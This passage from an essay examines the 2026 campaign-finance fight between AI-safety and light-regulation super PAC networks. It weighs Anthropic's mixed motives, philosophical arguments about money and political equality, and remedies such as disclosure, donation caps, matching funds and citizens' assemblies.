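4. So argument and conviction can't justify the influence they gain that way.

There is good evidence that Public First does both. Its super PACs left AI out of ads in Texas, and Koltai found that they also ran ads that appeared to support or criticize President Trump depending on the audience. Koltai also found that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to those super PACs. Presumably all of that money came from unnamed donors, since Anthropic's gifts can't pay for election campaigns.

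The American Prospect (2026) warned that when Leading the Future pays for an ad about housing or jobs, it will be "vitally important to point out what is really going on." The same advice applies to Public First. Bores blamed a "handful of oligarchs" for spending more than $10 million on the race. According to a Politico tally cited by City & State (2026), his own wealthy supporters had spent about $18 million, compared with $8 million from the industry's side.

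Advocates can reply that if they refuse to use these methods, the industry will still use them, and it has far more money to draw on. *The Influence Machine*, a personal newsletter, reports that technology companies with major AI operations spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while safety groups had disclosed only about $5.5 million in PAC spending by the following May. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one covers lobbying and the other covers election spending, and the safeguards camp spent more on the elections after that.

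A group can use super PACs while trying to ban them without being hypocritical, just as a country can favor disarmament and still keep an army while its neighbor has one. This reasoning justifies matching the industry's money, but not hiding donors or leaving AI out of the ads. Public First could name its donors and mention AI in its ads without spending less.

Some donors have a reason to stay anonymous. Brad Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google, who might fear for their jobs, although other employees of those companies have given openly. Ads about AI might win fewer votes than ads about Trump, but Public First has less of an excuse than Leading the Future to avoid the subject, because most Americans want more regulation of AI.

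The Guardrails Alliance has been more direct about its reason for spending, though its money is still outside money. In October it announced a campaign against candidates of both parties who had the AI industry's support, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

QuitGPT offers an alternative to matching the money by asking politicians to refuse it. But its pledge names only Leading the Future, so a politician can sign it and still welcome Public First's help. A pledge covering both networks would better answer the charge that both camps use the same means. The safeguards camp would also give up more under such a pledge, since it spent more in 2026.

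### Mixed motives

Anthropic's role makes it possible to see the whole fight as a dispute between companies:

1. Anthropic funds part of the safeguards camp and would have to obey many of the rules that camp wants.
2. A rule can help a company by burdening its competitors more.
3. So Anthropic's support for a rule doesn't show whether the company is acting for the public or for itself.
4. So the groups it funds can look like a corporate faction, as Leading the Future does.

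Anthropic denied this when it announced its first donation in February 2026. It wrote that the policies it supported would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less," and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. In July it also asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and civil penalties.

A statement quoted by The Verge Today accused Anthropic, its investors and their allies of "trying to buy regulatory control of AI for themselves." Molly White told NPR, in a report carried by WYSU, that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies compete for staff, customers and investors.

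Suppose an audit rule would cost $60 million for a company starting from nothing and $10 million for one that already does most of the required work. The second company would still come out ahead if the rule brought it more than $10 million in profit from its competitors' customers. Exempting small developers answers the charge that Anthropic wants to shut out start-ups, but Anthropic could still gain in this way at the expense of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which the rule would cover.

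Anthropic's proposal that governments be able to block dangerous models is harder to explain as self-interest. The company makes some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first companies subject to that power. But a company may welcome a test that it expects to pass and its competitors could fail. Support for a rule that clearly burdened Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of conviction.

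The light-regulation camp faces a similar suspicion. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, told The American Prospect that Leading the Future says it supports a national framework but opposes every particular proposal. His claim is overstated, since the network supports the final RAISE Act, but the network also spent heavily against a sponsor of the act who had wanted a stronger version.

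Mixed motives don't make a rule bad. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers could both support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while the bootleggers wanted less competition. The bootleggers' support didn't make the Baptists insincere, and it had no bearing on whether the law was good.

The evidence about who else gives is mixed. Other donors supplied at least $60 million of Public First Action's first $80 million, so Anthropic doesn't pay for the camp alone. But many of the donors we know about have ties to the company. They include its chief executive and many of its employees. The statement quoted by The Verge Today also describes Chris Larsen, who paid for most of a super PAC supporting Bores, as an Anthropic investor. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, and the labor unions behind the Guardrails Alliance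 are exceptions, so "corporate faction" is too strong a description of the whole camp. Public First could best disprove it by publishing the donor names it withholds.

### From caring too much to buying influence

The original objection was that safety advocates had more influence because they cared more than other people. The arguments about escalation, shared means and mixed motives don't depend on how much anyone cares.

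Suppose Congress could ban all outside spending on elections and did so. Volunteers would still phone their representatives about AI, researchers would still testify, and both would still have more influence than people who stayed home. But the complaints about crowded airwaves and hidden donors would no longer apply. The complaint about motives would still partly apply because companies could still lobby.

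The industry's spending therefore strengthens the objection to buying influence, whichever camp does it, but not the objection to caring a great deal. It is harder to say which objection applies to a donor who pays a researcher to study AI risk full time. Other people can check the researcher's argument whoever pays her salary, whereas an ad about a candidate's loyalty to Trump contains no argument about AI to check. But the donor's money still affects which arguments anyone has time to develop, and few call center workers have a donor paying them to work out what AI policy should do for them.

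### Is unequal spending wrong in itself?

White found that most of the crypto and AI money in the competitive races of 2026 supported losing candidates. If buying influence is wrong only when it works, much of that spending wasted the donors' money but did no great wrong to anyone else.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano's *Money in Politics* (2012) gives reasons to look beyond election results. It describes four ways that money can affect politics. Money can buy legislators' votes, act as a gatekeeper for the political agenda, and shape what the public and legislators think. It can also give its owners independent power over whether a policy succeeds, for instance if a company can respond to a law by building its data center in another state. A donor can do most of these things without electing anyone. An ad can distort a debate even if the candidate it supports loses, and a good candidate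 may never run because she can't find a rich supporter.

The law professor Richard Hasen argues for the stronger view that voters should have roughly equal political power in *Plutocrats United* (2016). He imagines a lottery whose winner chooses the district's representative. Everyone gets one ticket and can buy more. Nearly everyone would call this unfair, and it would be unfair even when the person with the most tickets lost. This suggests that unequal chances can be wrong whatever the outcome.

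Ryan Pevnick, a political theorist at New York University, shares some of Hasen's worries but thinks equal power is the wrong standard. In *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*, he argues that a scholar who writes a persuasive book may gain far more influence than other citizens, as does a president who wins an election, and that neither wrongs anyone by doing so. Critics who condemn billionaires' spending on principle have to explain why the same principle doesn't condemn the scholar and the president.

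He also distinguishes formal power, such as a vote in an election or in Congress, from informal power, the ability to get other people to use their formal power as you want. Hasen's lottery sells formal power, while a super PAC donor still has to persuade voters or put pressure on officials. Pevnick's example of informal power is a gun-control group that threatens to spend $1 million against a representative. Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both AI networks were doing something close to this, "sending a signal to other politicians" about what happens to those who lead on AI rules. Pevnick argues that the two kinds of power raise different concerns, so a standard for distributing one doesn't automatically apply to the other, though he doesn't claim that such pressure is always fair.

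Many philosophers use a standard that avoids his examples. *Political Equality of What?* (Wodak 2023) describes the dominant view as equality of opportunity for influence, not equal influence. On that view, a scientist may gain influence by persuading people, but a billionaire shouldn't have a better chance of being heard just because she is rich. McGinnis (2016) objects that equal rights to speak always lead to unequal influence, because some people are articulate, famous or intensely interested in a subject. If we tolerate a celebrity's advantage, why not a billionaire's? One answer is that a donor with $25 million can pay for articulate writers, celebrities and people to knock on doors, but an articulate person can't easily turn her skill into $25 million.

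Pevnick's main doubt about spending limits is that they may keep some ideas from becoming widely known among voters. Reaching millions of people takes a lot of repetition, which costs money. *Does the Egalitarian Rationale for Campaign Finance Reform Succeed?* (2016) gives the example of Ross Perot, a billionaire who paid for his own presidential campaign and raised issues that other candidates ignored. Even voters who rejected Perot had heard another point of view. Pevnick claimed only a presumption against limits, which other considerations could outweigh.

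Bennett replied that more spending can leave each voter hearing fewer different arguments, because the rich are a small group with somewhat similar views and their ads take up attention that could have gone to others. The variety of arguments a voter hears is what matters, and more political speech doesn't guarantee it. Bennett added that donors can have this effect even if they sincerely want to help the country.

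Both sides of this debate focus mainly on speech that honestly tries to persuade. Perot told voters what he wanted, but American Mission's ad for Chris Gober didn't tell them what its donors wanted on AI, and neither did Public First's ads in Texas. Pevnick's argument can justify the early ad against Bores, which at least said that state AI laws would crush innovation, but it offers little support for most of the networks' advertising.

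The harm can also lie in how officials treat people. *Political Equality* (Beramendi, Besley and Levi 2022) treats political equality as equal consideration, which depends on the relations between citizens and can't be measured the way income can. On this view, a woman whose representative ignores her because she has no money to give has a complaint even if Congress happens to pass the law she wanted.

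On balance, unequal influence isn't wrong in itself, but an advantage that comes from wealth needs a justification even when the donor's candidate loses. A loss reduces the harm the advantage does, so the defeats of 2026 make the case against both networks less serious but don't remove it.

### Remedies

Each of the main proposals answers a different part of the objection:

| Remedy | What it would address | What it would leave |
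|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden donors and doubts about their motives | The amount of money |
| Limits on gifts to super PACs | Escalation and unequal wealth | Lobbying |
| Public matching funds or vouchers | Candidates' dependence on rich supporters | Super PACs' freedom to spend |
| Citizens' assemblies | The public's lack of say over the terms of AI laws | Election spending |

Disclosure would help most with shared means and mixed motives. If both camps' nonprofits had to name their donors, people could see how much of the safeguards camp depends on Anthropic and its staff, and who pays for Build American AI. But disclosure wouldn't slow the escalation. It might even make a threat more effective, because a legislator has to know who could attack her to fear them. Disclosure rules also need enforcement. Campaign Legal Center alleges that Leading the Future's affiliates used shell companies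 to evade the existing rules.

A limit on donations would address the money directly. Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap on individual gifts to super PACs in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it the next year. In August 2026, with the case still undecided, Mohapatra (2026) argued that the cap would keep anonymous interests from pouring money into a race days before the vote. Four people gave Leading the Future $75 million, an amount that would require at least 15,000 donors under such a cap if each gave once.

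The courts are the main obstacle to limiting political spending. New America's *Political Opportunity* (2015) explains that they have allowed limits on political money to prevent corruption but not to promote equality, so a good philosophical argument for equality doesn't help a state defend such a limit in court. Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal framework that permits unlimited spending, which would require the Supreme Court to reverse its rulings or the country to amend the Constitution.

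Public matching funds avoid that problem by adding money from ordinary people instead of limiting money from the rich. In New York City's program, a candidate for mayor can receive $8 in public money for every dollar a resident gives, up to $250. A $250 donation becomes $2,250, so about 3,600 such donors could provide the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores, compared with 32,000 without the match. Congressional candidates have no such program. If they did, a candidate in Lasher's position could reject both AI companies without needing Bloomberg's help.

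But matching funds can't automatically rise with a super PAC's spending, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona program that gave candidates more public money when their opponents or outside groups spent more. Matching also doesn't have to aim to give every candidate an equal budget. Pevnick (2019) argues in *Should campaign finance reform aim to level the playing field?* that this goal lacks a compelling justification. Matching gives more to candidates with more small donors, so candidates' budgets can still differ.

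Hasen would give every citizen a $100 voucher for political donations and limit what anyone can spend to $25,000 on one election and $500,000 over two years. Pevnick pointed out that a rich person could still spend 5,000 times as much as someone with only a voucher, which is a large gap for a plan based on equal power. But Marc Andreessen's $25 million is worth 250,000 vouchers, so the plan would make the gap 50 times smaller.

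A citizens' assembly wouldn't change election spending. Its organizers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, then ask them to recommend a policy after hearing from experts and campaigners. The group isn't an elite by Landemore's test, because its members are chosen at random. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters approved removing the ban in 2018.

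An assembly on AI could consider questions on which most people have no settled view, such as how soon a developer must report a safety incident or when federal law should override state laws. Such an assembly would resemble the jury that Kendall and Carey imagined. Money could still influence the assembly through the choice of experts, since donors pay many of the specialists on both sides. The Irish government put the abortion question to a referendum, but the United States has no national referendum. An assembly's advice on AI would therefore go to members of Congress, who would face the same super PACs at the next election.
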